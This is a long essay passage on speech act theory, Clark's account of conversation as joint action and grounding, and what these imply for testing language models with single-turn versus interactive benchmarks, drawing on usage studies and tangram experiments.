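Searle was well aware that his rules describe a speaker, a hearer and a single utterance. In *Conversation*, he makes fun of the traditional picture, in which a speaker walks up to a hearer, lets off "an acoustic blast", and the two go their separate ways. The essay grew out of a lecture he gave in Brazil in 1981 and revised several times.

Searle, however, did not think the theory could simply be extended to conversation. Parret and Verschueren, in *(On) Searle on Conversation*, summarise two theses from the lecture: conversation has no intrinsic structure about which a relevant theory could be formed, and it has no constitutive rules. The second thesis is plausible for talk like Steff's with the friend, which can change subject and still be a conversation, whereas a promise that met none of the conditions for promising would not be a promise.

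The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff disagreed. In 1974, he, Harvey Sacks and Gail Jefferson had published rules for taking turns in conversation. The current speaker may pick the next one, such as by asking someone a question. Otherwise anyone may start, and if nobody does, the current speaker may go on. Searle objected that these could not be rules because nobody follows them. In his view, people follow a rule only if it is the reason they behave as they do.

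In *To Searle on Conversation*, Schegloff replies that people do follow turn-taking rules, and that listeners do it by noticing where a turn could be complete, normally without waiting for a silence. In one recording, an old man is telling a tourist how a funfair changed a park. A man called Parky starts speaking at a point where the old man's sentence could have ended, stops when it continues, tries again at the next such point, and gets his turn on the third attempt. Schegloff doesn't mind calling these practices instead of rules, as long as Searle accepts that the participants orient to them.

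His evidence shows that conversation takes skill beyond performing one act after another. But typed dialogue would not test this skill, because pressing a key ends the turn and nobody has to judge when a sentence might be over.

A family exchange that Nielsen takes from a conversation analysis textbook is more useful to the critics. A mother asks, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Her son Russ thinks she is about to tell him and says, "Who?" She answers, "I don't know!" Russ realizes it was a real question and says, "Oh, probably Mr. Murphy and Dad". His first reply rested on a reasonable guess about her illocutionary act, and her next remark let him correct it. A single-turn test would have to mark the first reply right or wrong without giving him that chance.

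Searle's own theory supports a narrower test of whether a model recognises which act someone is performing and responds suitably. Isolated prompts can do much of this, for instance by checking whether a model takes "Can you steady the ladder?" as a request for help rather than a question about its own strength. Justifying tests in dialogue requires further evidence that people often settle the force of an utterance over several turns, as Russ and his mother did.

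### Whether a model can perform the act

If speaking is acting, one can ask whether a language model performs an act when it writes "I promise" or "Watch out". Sceptics can start from Searle's argument that to take marks as a message, we have to suppose that a being with certain intentions produced them. Scholars who try to decipher Mayan inscriptions assume this about the carvers, and they would have nothing to decipher if they learned that water had worn the marks into the stone.

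Searle thinks intention is not enough for meaning, though. He imagines a captured American soldier in the Second World War who tries to convince his Italian captors that he is a German officer by reciting the only line of German he knows, from a poem about lemon trees. The soldier intends them to take him as saying that he is an officer, but the words don't mean that. A language model is in something like the opposite position, since it handles the conventions of German very well but the sceptic doubts that it intends anything.

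Austin leaves more room for the idea that a language model can promise, because he distrusts explanations of promising that depend on the speaker's inner state. He quotes Euripides' Hippolytus, who says that his tongue swore but his heart did not. Austin says that treating a promise as an "inward and spiritual act" gives Hippolytus an excuse, along with the bigamist and the bettor who refuses to pay. He thinks we should hold speakers to their words. If an insincere promise is still a promise, then a model's lack of the right inner state does not by itself show that it has not promised.

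But for Austin, the source of the words matters. He says that a monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" has not said a word, because the noise has to be uttered as belonging to a vocabulary. His conditions also require suitable persons, and he compares naming a ship without any authority to a marriage with a monkey. Today's models use words far more systematically than the monkey, so they may meet the first requirement. Whether they meet the second depends on whether people accept them as parties to promises. Fenoglio, who holds that only people are accountable for what a model says, in effect does not.

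Often nobody has to settle whether a model intended anything by its words, because a person or company can be the speaker. If a shop puts a model in charge of refunds and the model writes "Your refund is approved", the shop can count as having approved it, because the shop chose to use the model to carry out an accepted procedure.

Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, applies a related idea to testing. Evaluators usually treat an answer as a symptom, meaning evidence of what is going on inside the system, and judge how good the system is by comparing its answer with the expected one. Schlangen argues that in most real situations people treat an answer as a signal, by which someone makes a commitment to others. They want to know why the computer answered no, and who takes responsibility if the reasons are bad.

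He accepts that making the symptoms more reliable is related to improving the signals, but he thinks the relation is far from straightforward. A system that is right 99% of the time is a better source than one that is right 80% of the time, but a person who gets a wrong answer still needs somebody to complain to, however accurate the system is.

Schlangen thinks researchers may be able to build systems that justify their answers when challenged, but he very much doubts that commitment can ever be separated from human involvement. He suggests that large language models may turn out to be able to model language understanding but not to understand language.

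Testers need at least a second turn to check whether a model can justify an answer, but that turn can be scripted in advance and can be as short as "Why?" Checking whether the model gives way to good objections but not bad ones is better done interactively, since the objections have to address the reasons it has just given. Testers can also check later whether a model did what it said it would do, such as asking before it paid for a flight, but they would have to read the terms of service to find out who will refund the fare if it didn't ask.

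## Clark: language use as joint action

Austin noticed that a bet generally needs someone to take it. Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, thinks that everything people do with language similarly takes at least two parties, although one may be imaginary. In *Using Language*, Clark (1996) argues that language use is "really a form of joint action", an action that two or more people carry out by coordinating with each other.

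Clark's main example is a piano duet. When Clark plays a Mozart sonata by himself, he decides when to start, how fast to go and where to slow down. When he plays a Mozart duet with his friend Michael, they have to decide all of this together. Clark calls the solo an autonomous action and the duet a joint action. Each player's part in the duet is a participatory action, which an individual performs only as part of a joint action. The parts can be quite different, as when a shop assistant slips a shoe onto a foot that the customer is holding out.

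Clark also imagines playing his part of the duet twice on an electronic keyboard, once alone and once with Michael. Someone listening to only that part through earphones might not notice any difference, even though Clark was adjusting to Michael throughout the second performance. The difference matters to a tester because the solo performance gives no evidence of how well the player would cope if Michael unexpectedly slowed down.

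Clark views speaking and listening as participatory actions too. He contrasts this with a picture of language as telegraphy, in which one person encodes and sends an idea and another decodes it. If that picture were right, researchers could study the sender and the receiver separately, and a reading test would measure everything the receiver does.

### Four levels of coordination

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, take an example from a collection of recorded British conversations. A man they call Alan asks Beth whether she was there "when they erected the new signs". She asks which new signs, and he explains that he means little notice boards showing people where to go. Then she says no. For the question to work, Alan and Beth have to coordinate at four levels:

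1. **Attending.** Alan must get Beth to attend to his voice. If she had missed it, she might have said "What?"
2. **Identifying.** Beth must identify his words. If she had been unsure of "erected", she might have asked, "Did what to the new signs?"
3. **Understanding.** Beth must understand what Alan means by the words, including which signs he is talking about. This is where they run into trouble.
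4. **Taking up.** Beth must consider doing what Alan wants, which is to answer. She could have replied, "I'll never tell."

Success at each level depends on success at the levels below it, so evidence about a higher level is also evidence about the lower ones. When Beth says "no", she shows that she understood which signs Alan meant, and therefore that she heard him and identified his words. Her "no" is convincing partly because she just asked a sensible question. A model's "no" to a BoolQ question is weaker evidence, because a model that ignored the question would still be right some of the time.

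Clark uses "uptake" differently from Austin, for whom it means the hearer's understanding. Understanding is Clark's third level and uptake is his fourth, which a hearer can refuse even after understanding. In the chapter *Joint projects*, an academic interviewing a prospective student asks what modern poets she has been reading, and she says that she likes Robert Graves very much. Clark counts this as completing what the interviewer proposed, though in slightly altered form.

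### Common ground

Alan and Beth stumbled over the signs because the words "the new signs" did not pick out anything they both had in mind. Clark calls what participants take themselves to know and believe together their common ground. His chapter *Common ground* defines it more strictly. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if there is some basis *b* such that:

- everyone in the group has information that *b* holds;
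- *b* indicates to everyone that everyone has this information;
- *b* indicates to everyone that *p*.

In Clark's example, he and his son are looking at a conch shell on a beach. The scene is the basis for their common ground. Each can see it, each can see that the other sees it too, and both can tell from it that there is a shell between them.

Clark's shared basis is meant to answer an objection to common ground. Many theorists had defined common ground as an endless series: I know there is a shell, I know that you know it, I know that you know that I know it, and so on. Critics pointed out that nobody could hold all these thoughts, and some gave up on common ground altogether. Clark agrees that nobody could, but thinks a shared basis makes it unnecessary. He also points out that individuals act only on their own beliefs about what they share. For example, he might take the shell for a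 snail shell, assume his son does too, and discover the mistake only when his son asks, "What snail shell?"

Some common ground is communal and comes from belonging to the same groups, such as speakers of English or lovers of classical music. The rest is personal and comes from shared experience, including the conversation so far. A language model arguably has plenty to draw on for communal common ground. But when it receives a self-contained prompt, its personal common ground with the writer is limited to that prompt.

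### Contributions and grounding

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) discuss a conversation in which Alan says to Barbara, "do you and your husband have a car". She says, "have a car?" He says yeah, and she says no. They argue that Alan had not yet managed to ask his question when he finished his first sentence, because Barbara had not understood him.

They conclude that a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, Alan puts forward an utterance for Barbara to consider. In the acceptance phase, Barbara gives evidence that she thinks she understands it, which she expects to convince Alan as well. Her query and his "yeah" both belong to the acceptance phase, which ends when she starts to answer.

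Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. The participants try to reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion varies with what they are doing. A caller who gives a telephone number may expect to hear it repeated digit by digit, while a friend telling a story may be content with a nod.

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, rank the evidence of understanding a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest. The listener can keep paying attention, make a relevant next contribution, say "uh huh", show what they have understood (for instance with a paraphrase), or repeat the speaker's words exactly. The ranking explains why people don't confirm each other's confirmations forever, since each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the last. For example, when one person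 reads out the book number "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says yes, and the second says thanks.

People in a conversation also try to minimise their combined effort, which Clark calls the principle of least joint effort. Speakers therefore don't always plan a perfect sentence before they start talking. In an example from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), someone says, "That tree has, uh, uh", the listener supplies "tentworms", and the speaker says "yeah". The first speaker could have searched for the word alone, but it was quicker to get help.

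### Listeners and layers

Suppose Alan asks Barbara whether she has seen his dog run by. Connie is also in the conversation, and Damon isn't but can hear it. In Clark's terms, Barbara is the addressee, Connie is a side participant, and Damon is an overhearer. Alan should make sure that Connie can follow, but he has no such responsibility to Damon. He might even say "you-know-what" instead of "my dog" so that Damon won't understand. Clark thinks Barbara and Damon interpret the question by different processes, because Barbara, unlike Damon, can count on Alan having chosen words she will understand.

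Conversations can also contain pretence. In the chapter *Layering*, a husband called Ken says of the lessons he gives that he is cheap. His wife Margaret replies, "I've always felt that about you." She is pretending to assert that Ken is cheap in order to tease him, and he laughs and tells her to shut up. Clark describes this as two layers of action, with a pretended assertion built on top of a real exchange. He treats jokes, novels and plays in the same way, so his theory covers the kinds of speech that Austin set aside. The participants have to recognise every layer. Someone who took the characters in a joke to be real people would have misunderstood it.

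A test prompt such as "Book me a flight to Oslo on Friday" also has two layers. On the bottom layer a researcher is testing a model, and on the top layer a traveller is asking for a ticket. If nobody tells the model that the airline website is fake, it may have information about only the top layer. It can still book the right flight, but by Clark's standard it has not fully understood what is going on.

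### Clark against earlier theories

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs object to what they call the literary model of reference, in which speakers refer to things as if they were writing to distant readers. In this model, a speaker chooses a standard phrase that identifies one thing, such as "the clown with a red nose". The reference is complete once the speaker says the phrase, and the listener has no influence on it.

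In recorded speech, however, a reference often takes several steps. One speaker says "what's-his-name", knowing that it won't be enough, and then comes up with "Micky Cohn". Another forgets a woman's name and keeps describing her, as the tall redhead who lives across the street from Larry, until the listener supplies the name by interrupting with "Oh Gina!"

Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, find a similar simplification in an influential 1970 paper by David Olson, who held that language merely specifies one thing among a set of alternatives. A test in which a model chooses which of four photographs fits a caption has the same structure. The model receives the finished caption and plays no part in wording it.

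The literary model describes literature better than it describes conversation, however. Clark and Krych point out that reporters and novelists get no immediate feedback and still seem to be understood, apparently because they have learnt to write and revise in ways that prevent misunderstandings. This skill is valuable, and a test with one prompt and one answer can measure it quite well, for instance by asking a model to write assembly instructions and checking whether people can follow them.

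Clark's chapter *Meaning and understanding* makes a similar objection to theories of speech acts. In a drugstore, an assistant named Stone tells Clark, "I'll be right there." In the traditional view, she makes this promise by herself. Clark argues that meaning something requires the addressee to join in, so communicative acts are joint acts.

Clark and Krych attribute the one-sided view to Searle and quote his line about "an acoustic blast" as evidence, which is a little unfair because he was mocking that picture. But the objection does apply to his rules for requests and questions, which give the hearer no part in making either succeed.

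The disagreement is partly about what "ask" means. Clark and Brennan note that it can mean either uttering a question or getting the listener to recognise what you want to know, and they choose the second. A follower of Searle could choose the first and say that Alan asked Barbara about the car straight away but she didn't catch the question. Both sides would agree that Alan and Barbara had more to do before she could answer.

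Clark rejects theories that explain conversation by the speakers' plans, because people can't know in advance what their partners will do. Walker (1997), in a review of *Using Language*, replies that this criticism is aimed at planning programs from about 1971, and that later ones could adapt to an unpredictable partner. If so, dealing with a partner may be partly a matter of coping with a changing environment, and the long agent tasks of 2026 may exercise some of the same ability. Those tasks still leave out most of grounding, because the agent works with a command line rather than a conversation partner.

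Jones (2015), in *'Coordination' (Herbert H Clark), 'integration' (Roy Harris) and the foundations of communication theory*, criticises Clark from the opposite side. He sympathises with the linguist Roy Harris, who held that people make signs afresh in each situation and that a language as a fixed system of words and meanings is a myth. Clark treats the conventional meanings of English words as part of the common ground of English speakers. Clark therefore leaves more for isolated questions to test than Harris would, since a model can show without a partner that it knows those meanings.

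### What a single-turn item keeps

Clark's account makes it possible to be fairly specific about what a single-turn benchmark leaves out.

| Process | What the item keeps | What the item removes |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | The model receives the whole prompt | Winning and keeping a partner's attention |
| Identifying | Reading the words | Asking for a repeat |
| Understanding | Working out what the question means | Asking what the writer meant |
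| Taking up | Answering, or sometimes declining | Negotiating a different task |
| Common ground | General knowledge and whatever the prompt supplies | Adding to it turn by turn |
| Acceptance | An answer that shows how the model took the question | The asker's reaction to the answer |
| Least joint effort | Writing an answer that is clear on its own | Sharing the work with the asker |

Single-turn scores are informative because single-turn prompts can still test most of the individual parts of understanding. But benchmark writers try to make each prompt self-contained. They wouldn't include the question "Were you there when they erected the new signs?" on its own. A careful writer would add a sentence explaining which signs they were, doing in advance the work that Alan and Beth did together. So a good single-turn item tests understanding after its writer has removed most of the need for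 grounding.

The asker's reaction matters too. In a conversation quoted by Clark and Schaefer, one person asks who evaluates a property, and the other says the surveyor for the building society. The first person says no, they meant who decides the asking price, and the other replies "whatever people will pay". A single-turn test would stop at the first answer, as it would at Russ's first reply to his mother.

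A scripted multi-turn test restores only some of this. The model can build on earlier turns, but a message written in advance can't be evidence that the user accepted or misunderstood what the model said. An interactive test can restore that evidence, though typed chat still leaves out nods, pointing and tone of voice. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan (1998) treats using a computer as a coordinated activity much like conversation and observes that electronic contexts are often impoverished.

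Answering an isolated question can still count as language use under Clark's definition. Clark holds that writers and readers act jointly even when they are far apart, and he counts textbooks and newspaper reports as examples. Critics can therefore cite him to argue that such questions leave out important processes, but neither he nor Wittgenstein helps them argue that answering the questions isn't real language use.

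### Is a benchmarked model an overhearer?

By Clark's definitions, a model that can't ask the writer of a prompt questions is still an addressee, because a tester normally writes a prompt for a model to answer. Damon's position is different because Alan wasn't talking to him. The tester usually has a type of reader in mind and not one particular model, but so does a newspaper reporter.

BoolQ is a mixed case. The model is the addressee of the instruction to answer yes or no, but it has to interpret a search query and an encyclopedia passage that other people wrote for other purposes.

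The description "overhearer" fits much better when a model learns from recorded dialogue. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, argue that researchers rely on overhearing at four stages: they may pay people to continue conversations that others began, ask outsiders to label what the participants were doing, train models on the transcripts, and have outsiders judge the results. In the usual training, a model learns to reproduce what one participant did next, given the conversation up to that point. The model has only the words, while the participant acted on what they had understood so far.

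Madureira and Schlangen are especially concerned with requests for clarification. In their example, Alice tells Bob that magpies are building a nest outside, and Bob says, "Building what?" Most people would probably have said something like "Awesome!" A model trained on Bob's reply learns one of many possible reactions but not the reason for it, which might be that he misheard.

They tested how predictable clarification requests are with a game called CoDraw, in which one player describes a scene and the other rebuilds it from clip art without seeing the original. Three annotators saw the dialogue so far and the partly built scene at 90 moments from recorded games, and decided whether they would ask for clarification. The player in the game had asked at half of these moments. One annotator wanted to ask at 36% of them and another at 85%.

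The annotators' decisions matched the original player's with an average F1 of 0.51. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the real requests without adding false ones. Madureira and Schlangen compare this with the best model score on the task, 0.41, and suggest that people who only listen in do little better than the models. But the two scores are hard to compare, because players in the game as a whole ask for clarification in only about 11% of their messages. On the pilot's sample, tossing a coin would score about 0.5, roughly the same as the annotators, and asking every time would score 0.67.

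Overhearing may not be the main reason. The three annotators agreed at only 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the figure fell to 0.02 when Madureira and Schlangen counted the original player as a fourth annotator. The annotators all had the same information, so most of their disagreement seems to come from differences in when people decide to ask. Separating the two explanations would require several players in the same conversation at the same moment, which is impossible without making some of them overhearers. Madureira and Schlangen also describe the study as a small pilot.

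They draw a useful distinction between the clarification potential of an utterance, which covers everything a listener could sensibly ask about it, and the clarification need of a particular listener. A test that requires a model to ask exactly where the recorded player asked would measure whether the model shares that player's needs. It would be fairer to check whether the model's request was reasonable. Madureira and Schlangen propose something like this, in which annotators would see several requests and say which are acceptable. Alternatively, a tester could let the game continue and compare the finished picture with the original.

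Madureira and Schlangen favour training models by having them take part in dialogues and learn from the outcomes, though this requires a good simulated partner. They also mention methods that train a model on people's preferences between its replies. These methods teach the model from its own words, but the preferences don't show it how the conversation would have continued.

Interactive tests make the model a participant, but the judge is often still an overhearer. Madureira and Schlangen note that people who evaluate a dialogue from outside can report only how it seems to them. The same limit applies to a language model that grades transcripts. A judge who reads Beth's final "no" can't tell whether she remembered the notice boards or just wanted to change the subject, whereas Alan could hear her voice and could have asked her.

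## Whether conversation is the chief use of language

Clark counts writing and reading as language use, but he doesn't think all settings are equal. He adopts the linguist Charles Fillmore's 1981 claim that face-to-face conversation is "the basic and primary use of language" and that any other use is best described by how it deviates from conversation. Fillmore assumed that this was neither particularly controversial nor in need of explanation. Schlangen also quotes Fillmore's claim when he discusses how to test models. The first premise of the argument from use is that people use language chiefly in social, task-based interaction. Fillmore's claim supports this premise better than Wittgenstein does, because Wittgenstein declined to rank uses.

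But "chief" can mean several things. Conversation might be:

- the most frequent use of language;
- the use that every society has;
- the first use that children learn;
- the first use that evolved;
- the use from which the others derive.

A use can be chief in one of these senses and not in another. For example, most people learnt to write by hand before learning to type, but many now type far more often.

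### Why Clark thinks conversation is basic

The first of Clark's three reasons is that face-to-face conversation is universal. Whole societies have no writing, and Clark cites an estimate from the time that about a sixth of the world's people were illiterate. Most people seldom take part in lectures, trials or church services, and when they do, they usually just listen.

Clark's second reason is that conversation needs no special training, whereas reading and writing take years of schooling. Most people also find it hard to lecture or tell a joke well without practice. But people may get their training in conversation without noticing, since small children talk with adults every day for years.

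The third reason is that children need conversation to learn their first language. They learn it almost entirely in conversation for the first two or three years, and apparently can't learn it from radio or television alone.

The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod made a similar case in 2004, pointing out that young children and illiterate adults can hold a conversation, while many people never learn to write well or give a speech. They thought conversation was easy because the partners help each other. Each tends to reuse words and sentence structures the other has just used, often without noticing, and this brings their understanding of the situation into line. The process is more automatic than Clark's grounding, but it also requires a partner, which someone reading an exam question doesn't have.

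Clark's third reason clearly doesn't apply to language models, which learnt language mostly from text. Schlangen points out that children begin with face-to-face talk and reach formal writing last, through school, while language technology began with formal writing and is only now moving towards conversation. He says this doesn't have to mean anything. But if people find conversation easy partly because they learnt it first, models may find formal text easy for the same reason. That would be another reason a reading exam shows less about a model than about Steff.

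None of the three reasons is about frequency. Clark does call face-to-face conversation the most common setting, but he argues for this by ruling out settings such as lectures, not by counting. He also has to account for people talking to themselves, as when they rehearse a speech, curse at a driver who can't hear them, or work through a sum. He replies that people do this in a language they learnt from others, as if they were talking to someone else, so private talk derives from conversation. That argument is reasonable, but private talk, like typing, could derive from conversation and still be more frequent.

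### Language for thought

Some linguists reject the first premise because they think language is mainly for thinking. Noam Chomsky has long made an argument for this view, which Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) report in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Most words have several meanings, and many sentences have several possible structures. Chomsky argues that this ambiguity would get in the way of communication, so communication can't be the primary use of language.

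Fedorenko and colleagues reply that our thoughts don't seem ambiguous, so we should not expect a medium of thought to be ambiguous. In communication, ambiguity saves effort because speakers can reuse short words and leave out what their listeners already know. When Alan asked Beth about "the new signs", the phrase could have referred to many different signs, but it would have been enough if she had already known which ones he meant.

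Most of their evidence comes from studies of the brain. Some people with severe damage to their language abilities can still do mathematics, plan, reason logically and work out what someone else believes. In healthy people, the brain areas that respond to understanding or producing sentences respond little during these kinds of thinking. Conversely, people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have varying degrees of intellectual disability, but their language can be close to typical.

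Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages have the features of an efficient code. For example, people find a sentence harder to produce and understand when related words are far apart. One can measure this separation by adding up the distances between each pair of grammatically linked words, counting neighbours as one apart. For the sentence "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the total is 13. If English put its verbs after their objects but kept prepositions before their nouns, the total would be 22. Languages rarely combine those two word orders. A study of 37 languages found that real sentences generally have lower totals than scrambled versions of them.

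This is good evidence that people can do many kinds of thinking without language, and that the need to communicate has shaped languages. It doesn't show how often people use language to think, since someone who could plan a journey without words might still usually use them. It also supports only part of the first premise, because communication need not be conversation. A code that is easy to produce and understand is just as useful to a newspaper reporter as to two friends talking.

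In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to the paper, Watumull (2024) compares language to art and argues that it is not "for" anything. He accepts that language can be a powerful instrument of communication, but holds that it creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. If he is right about that, somebody silently working through a hard problem is closer to the main use of language than somebody chatting, and a difficult single-turn question would be a rather good test of that use.

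The dispute is partly about how language evolved, but Fedorenko and colleagues avoid strong claims about this. Brains don't fossilise, and a trait that evolved for one purpose can later serve another. Testers can also leave the question open, because someone who wants a model to check a contract needs to know whether it can, even if the first speakers used language mainly to coordinate hunts.

### Talk without a task

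The first premise also includes the claim that interaction is task-based, which Clark's reasons don't cover. He holds that people always use language to do things, but he counts gossiping as one of those things. In that broad sense, a couple chatting over breakfast are doing something together, even though they have nothing to finish and can't fail at it.

Schlangen lists small talk with friends as a purpose of language, along with ordering dinner and teaching. His dialogue games suit ordering dinner much better than small talk. This makes sense for testing, because a tester can check whether the right dish arrived but would struggle to score a chat between friends. The games' focus on goals doesn't show, however, that most talk has one.

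### How far a typed chat is from conversation

Clark lists ten features of face-to-face conversation, taken from his work with Brennan, to explain what makes other settings less basic. He expects people to need more specialised skills in settings that lack more of these features. A typed chat with a model lacks most of them.

| Feature | In face-to-face conversation | In a typed chat with a model |
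|---|---|---|
| Copresence | The participants share the same surroundings | No |
| Visibility | They can see each other | No |
| Audibility | They can hear each other | No |
| Instantaneity | They notice each other's actions without delay | No, the model receives nothing until the user presses send |
| Evanescence | The medium fades quickly | No, the text stays on the screen |
| Recordlessness | Their actions leave no record | No, the chat leaves a transcript |
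| Simultaneity | They can speak and listen at the same time | No, they take turns |
| Extemporaneity | They make up what they say as they go | Partly, since the user can redraft a message before sending it |
| Self-determination | They decide for themselves what to do and when | Partly, since the model normally speaks only when the user has written something |
| Self-expression | They act as themselves | Partly, since the model plays a role that its developer chose |

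By Clark's criteria, a typed chat is a derived setting, though he says that when two people write and read at their terminals at the same time, the experience can resemble conversation quite closely. A spoken chat with a model would restore audibility and perhaps a few other features.

This is a problem for critics of single-turn benchmarks, because a BoolQ question would get nearly the same entries in the table. The main difference is in self-determination, since the asker can't decide to follow up. If face-to-face conversation matters most, Fillmore's claim supports testing robots or spoken dialogue more than it supports replacing typed questions with typed dialogue.

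Schlangen reduces the list to two dimensions, which fit the critics' view better. They are how interactive a setting is, meaning how much the addressee can influence what the speaker says, and how much context the participants share. Encyclopedia articles and reading exams are low on both, while a parent's conversation with a small child is high. A typed chat with follow-up questions is more interactive than an exam, and the shared context grows a little with each message.

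Schlangen's own position is that tests should cover situated uses of language as well as abstract ones. This is more modest than the first premise, because it requires only that conversation be an important use that differs from the others, not the chief one.

### What people use models for

People may use language models quite differently from how they talk with each other, so a tester who wants to know how well a model will serve its users needs to look at what those users do with it.

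In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a program to classify roughly a million messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. In about 49% of messages the user was asking for information or advice, in 40% the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task, and in 11% the user was expressing themselves without wanting either. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. "Task-based" therefore seems to describe people's use of ChatGPT better than it describes their talk with each other.

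According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. Outside work, asking is still the largest category of use.

How interactive this use is depends heavily on the source of the data. *WildChat* (2024) describes about a million conversations that users agreed to share, mostly in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. About 59% ended after one exchange. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 67% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from websites where visitors tried out various models. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of patients using a health chatbot, found 81.5%.

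In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied conversations that users had published as links. The median conversation had two exchanges for ChatGPT and Claude and one for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. People probably share the conversations they find most interesting, so these figures may not be typical.

Single exchanges are much less common when models work as agents. In *PersonaForge* (2026), only 24.1% of about 16,000 agent sessions had a single user message, and the median session had ten. Half of the sessions came from a deployed assistant's internal logs and half from two public datasets, so they don't represent agent use in general either.

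Counting conversations also gives a different impression from counting replies. Most *WildChat* conversations had no follow-up message, but the average was 2.52 exchanges, so about 60% of the model's replies answered a follow-up. The share was about 20% for the health chatbot, which gave 1,192 replies over 956 visits.

A follow-up message can also start a new activity. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted the messages in WildChat's longer conversations. About 55% of the follow-ups made a new request, as when one user said "hi" and then asked for a long poem about AI. Many of these could have been separate prompts. But about 36% asked the model to try again and gave it feedback, which a fixed set of isolated questions can't reproduce.

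Jin and colleagues found a different pattern when they recruited 1,058 people to chat with models about tasks the participants chose. About three-quarters of the follow-ups extended or built on the earlier task, and only about 4% were second attempts. The models were newer than WildChat's, so people may have had less to correct. But the two studies also used different categories, and Jin's participants knew that researchers were studying them.

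Those participants also wrote down thoughts they didn't send. In one example, someone inexperienced in international travel asked for help preparing for a trip and received a standard checklist. The traveller thought that it was generic and that it ignored the conference they were going to, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown. Counting that message as a second exchange would miss most of what had gone wrong in the first.

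People may stop after one exchange because they got what they wanted or because they gave up. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported in September 2025 that the share of Claude conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. Anthropic suggested that users might be achieving more of their goals in a single exchange.

How people use a language model also depends on the product. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had Claude write a blog post or article in the company's chat and Cowork products with people who did so in Claude Code, its coding agent. The requests were similar, but the median was 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the first group and a single human prompt in the second. A tester would need a simulated or real user to imitate the first group, but a single well-chosen prompt would usually be enough for the second.

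## Experiments with people: what interaction adds to understanding

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how much interaction helps people understand each other, which we can't learn from how often users send a second message. They usually give two people a task in which one knows something the other needs to know, and vary how much the two can respond to each other. Their results are the main evidence for the second premise of the argument from use, that interaction draws on abilities that isolated questions do not.

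### Agreeing on a name

Tangrams are figures that people make by arranging seven flat pieces. Many look vaguely human, and none has an established name. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated two students with a screen between them and gave each student cards showing the same 12 figures. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and needed to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each of the eight pairs did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

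The pairs had an error rate of only 2%, and they needed much less effort in later rounds. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first compared a figure to a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater".

Matchers accepted the director's opening description without further discussion for 18% of figures in the first round, 55% in the second and 84% in the sixth. When one director called a figure "the rabbit", the matcher said "Uh", and the director explained that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down.

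Directors also used fewer words towards the end of each round, when fewer figures remained to tell apart. In the first round they used about 4.6 fewer words for each successive figure, but in the sixth only about 0.4 fewer. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs take this smaller drop as evidence that the pairs had come to rely on names they had already agreed on, which worked regardless of which other figures remained. But directors who were down to 8 words per figure had few left to cut, so this is weaker evidence than the overall decline.

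A 1996 experiment by Brennan and Clark, which Clark and Bangerter describe, gives better evidence that such names belong to a particular pair. Speakers who had to pick out one of three shoes called it, for example, "the dress shoe". When it later appeared as the only shoe, most of them still said "the dress shoe", though "the shoe" would have been enough. With a new partner, they tended to drop the longer name. Not every pair agrees on a name, though. Two people working with tangrams never settled on what one figure looked like, so the director called it "your monk and my machine gun".

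Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs let all their pairs talk freely, so their experiment can't show that the matcher's responses caused the shortening. Krauss and Weinheimer had tested this in 1966 by having some speakers describe figures to a partner who could say things like "uh-huh" and "which one?", and others describe them into a tape recorder for a future listener. According to Clark and Bangerter, descriptions shrank from ten words to two with feedback but did not shrink without it. Catchpole (2006), in *Interaction in dialogue*, instead says that descriptions got shorter in both conditions, but more noticeably with feedback.

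In Catchpole's own tangram experiment, speakers who received feedback gave shorter descriptions overall. But when she counted only first references, feedback made little or no difference to how much the descriptions shortened with repetition. Speakers also reused about the same proportion of their words whether or not anyone responded. Some of the shortening therefore seems to come from speakers getting used to their own descriptions, which doesn't require a partner.

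A much larger study suggests that the basic effect also occurs in typed messages. Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction structure constrains the emergence of conventions in group communication*, ran 313 online games with 1,319 players, in which a director described abstract figures to between one and five matchers. Descriptions became shorter and choices more accurate in groups of all sizes, but large groups whose members could give little feedback had trouble settling on their own names for the figures. Fay (2000) found a similar limit in discussion groups. Groups of five talked as if in a series of two-person conversations, while members of ten-person groups tended to broadcast to everyone.

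### Hearing every word without taking part

In 1989, Schober and Clark tested whether people who overhear a conversation understand it as well as those taking part. They had other listeners try to arrange the tangrams as the director and matcher talked. These overhearers heard everything the matcher heard but couldn't speak, and Catchpole reports that they were less accurate than the matchers. If understanding were just a matter of decoding words, the overhearers should have done equally well.

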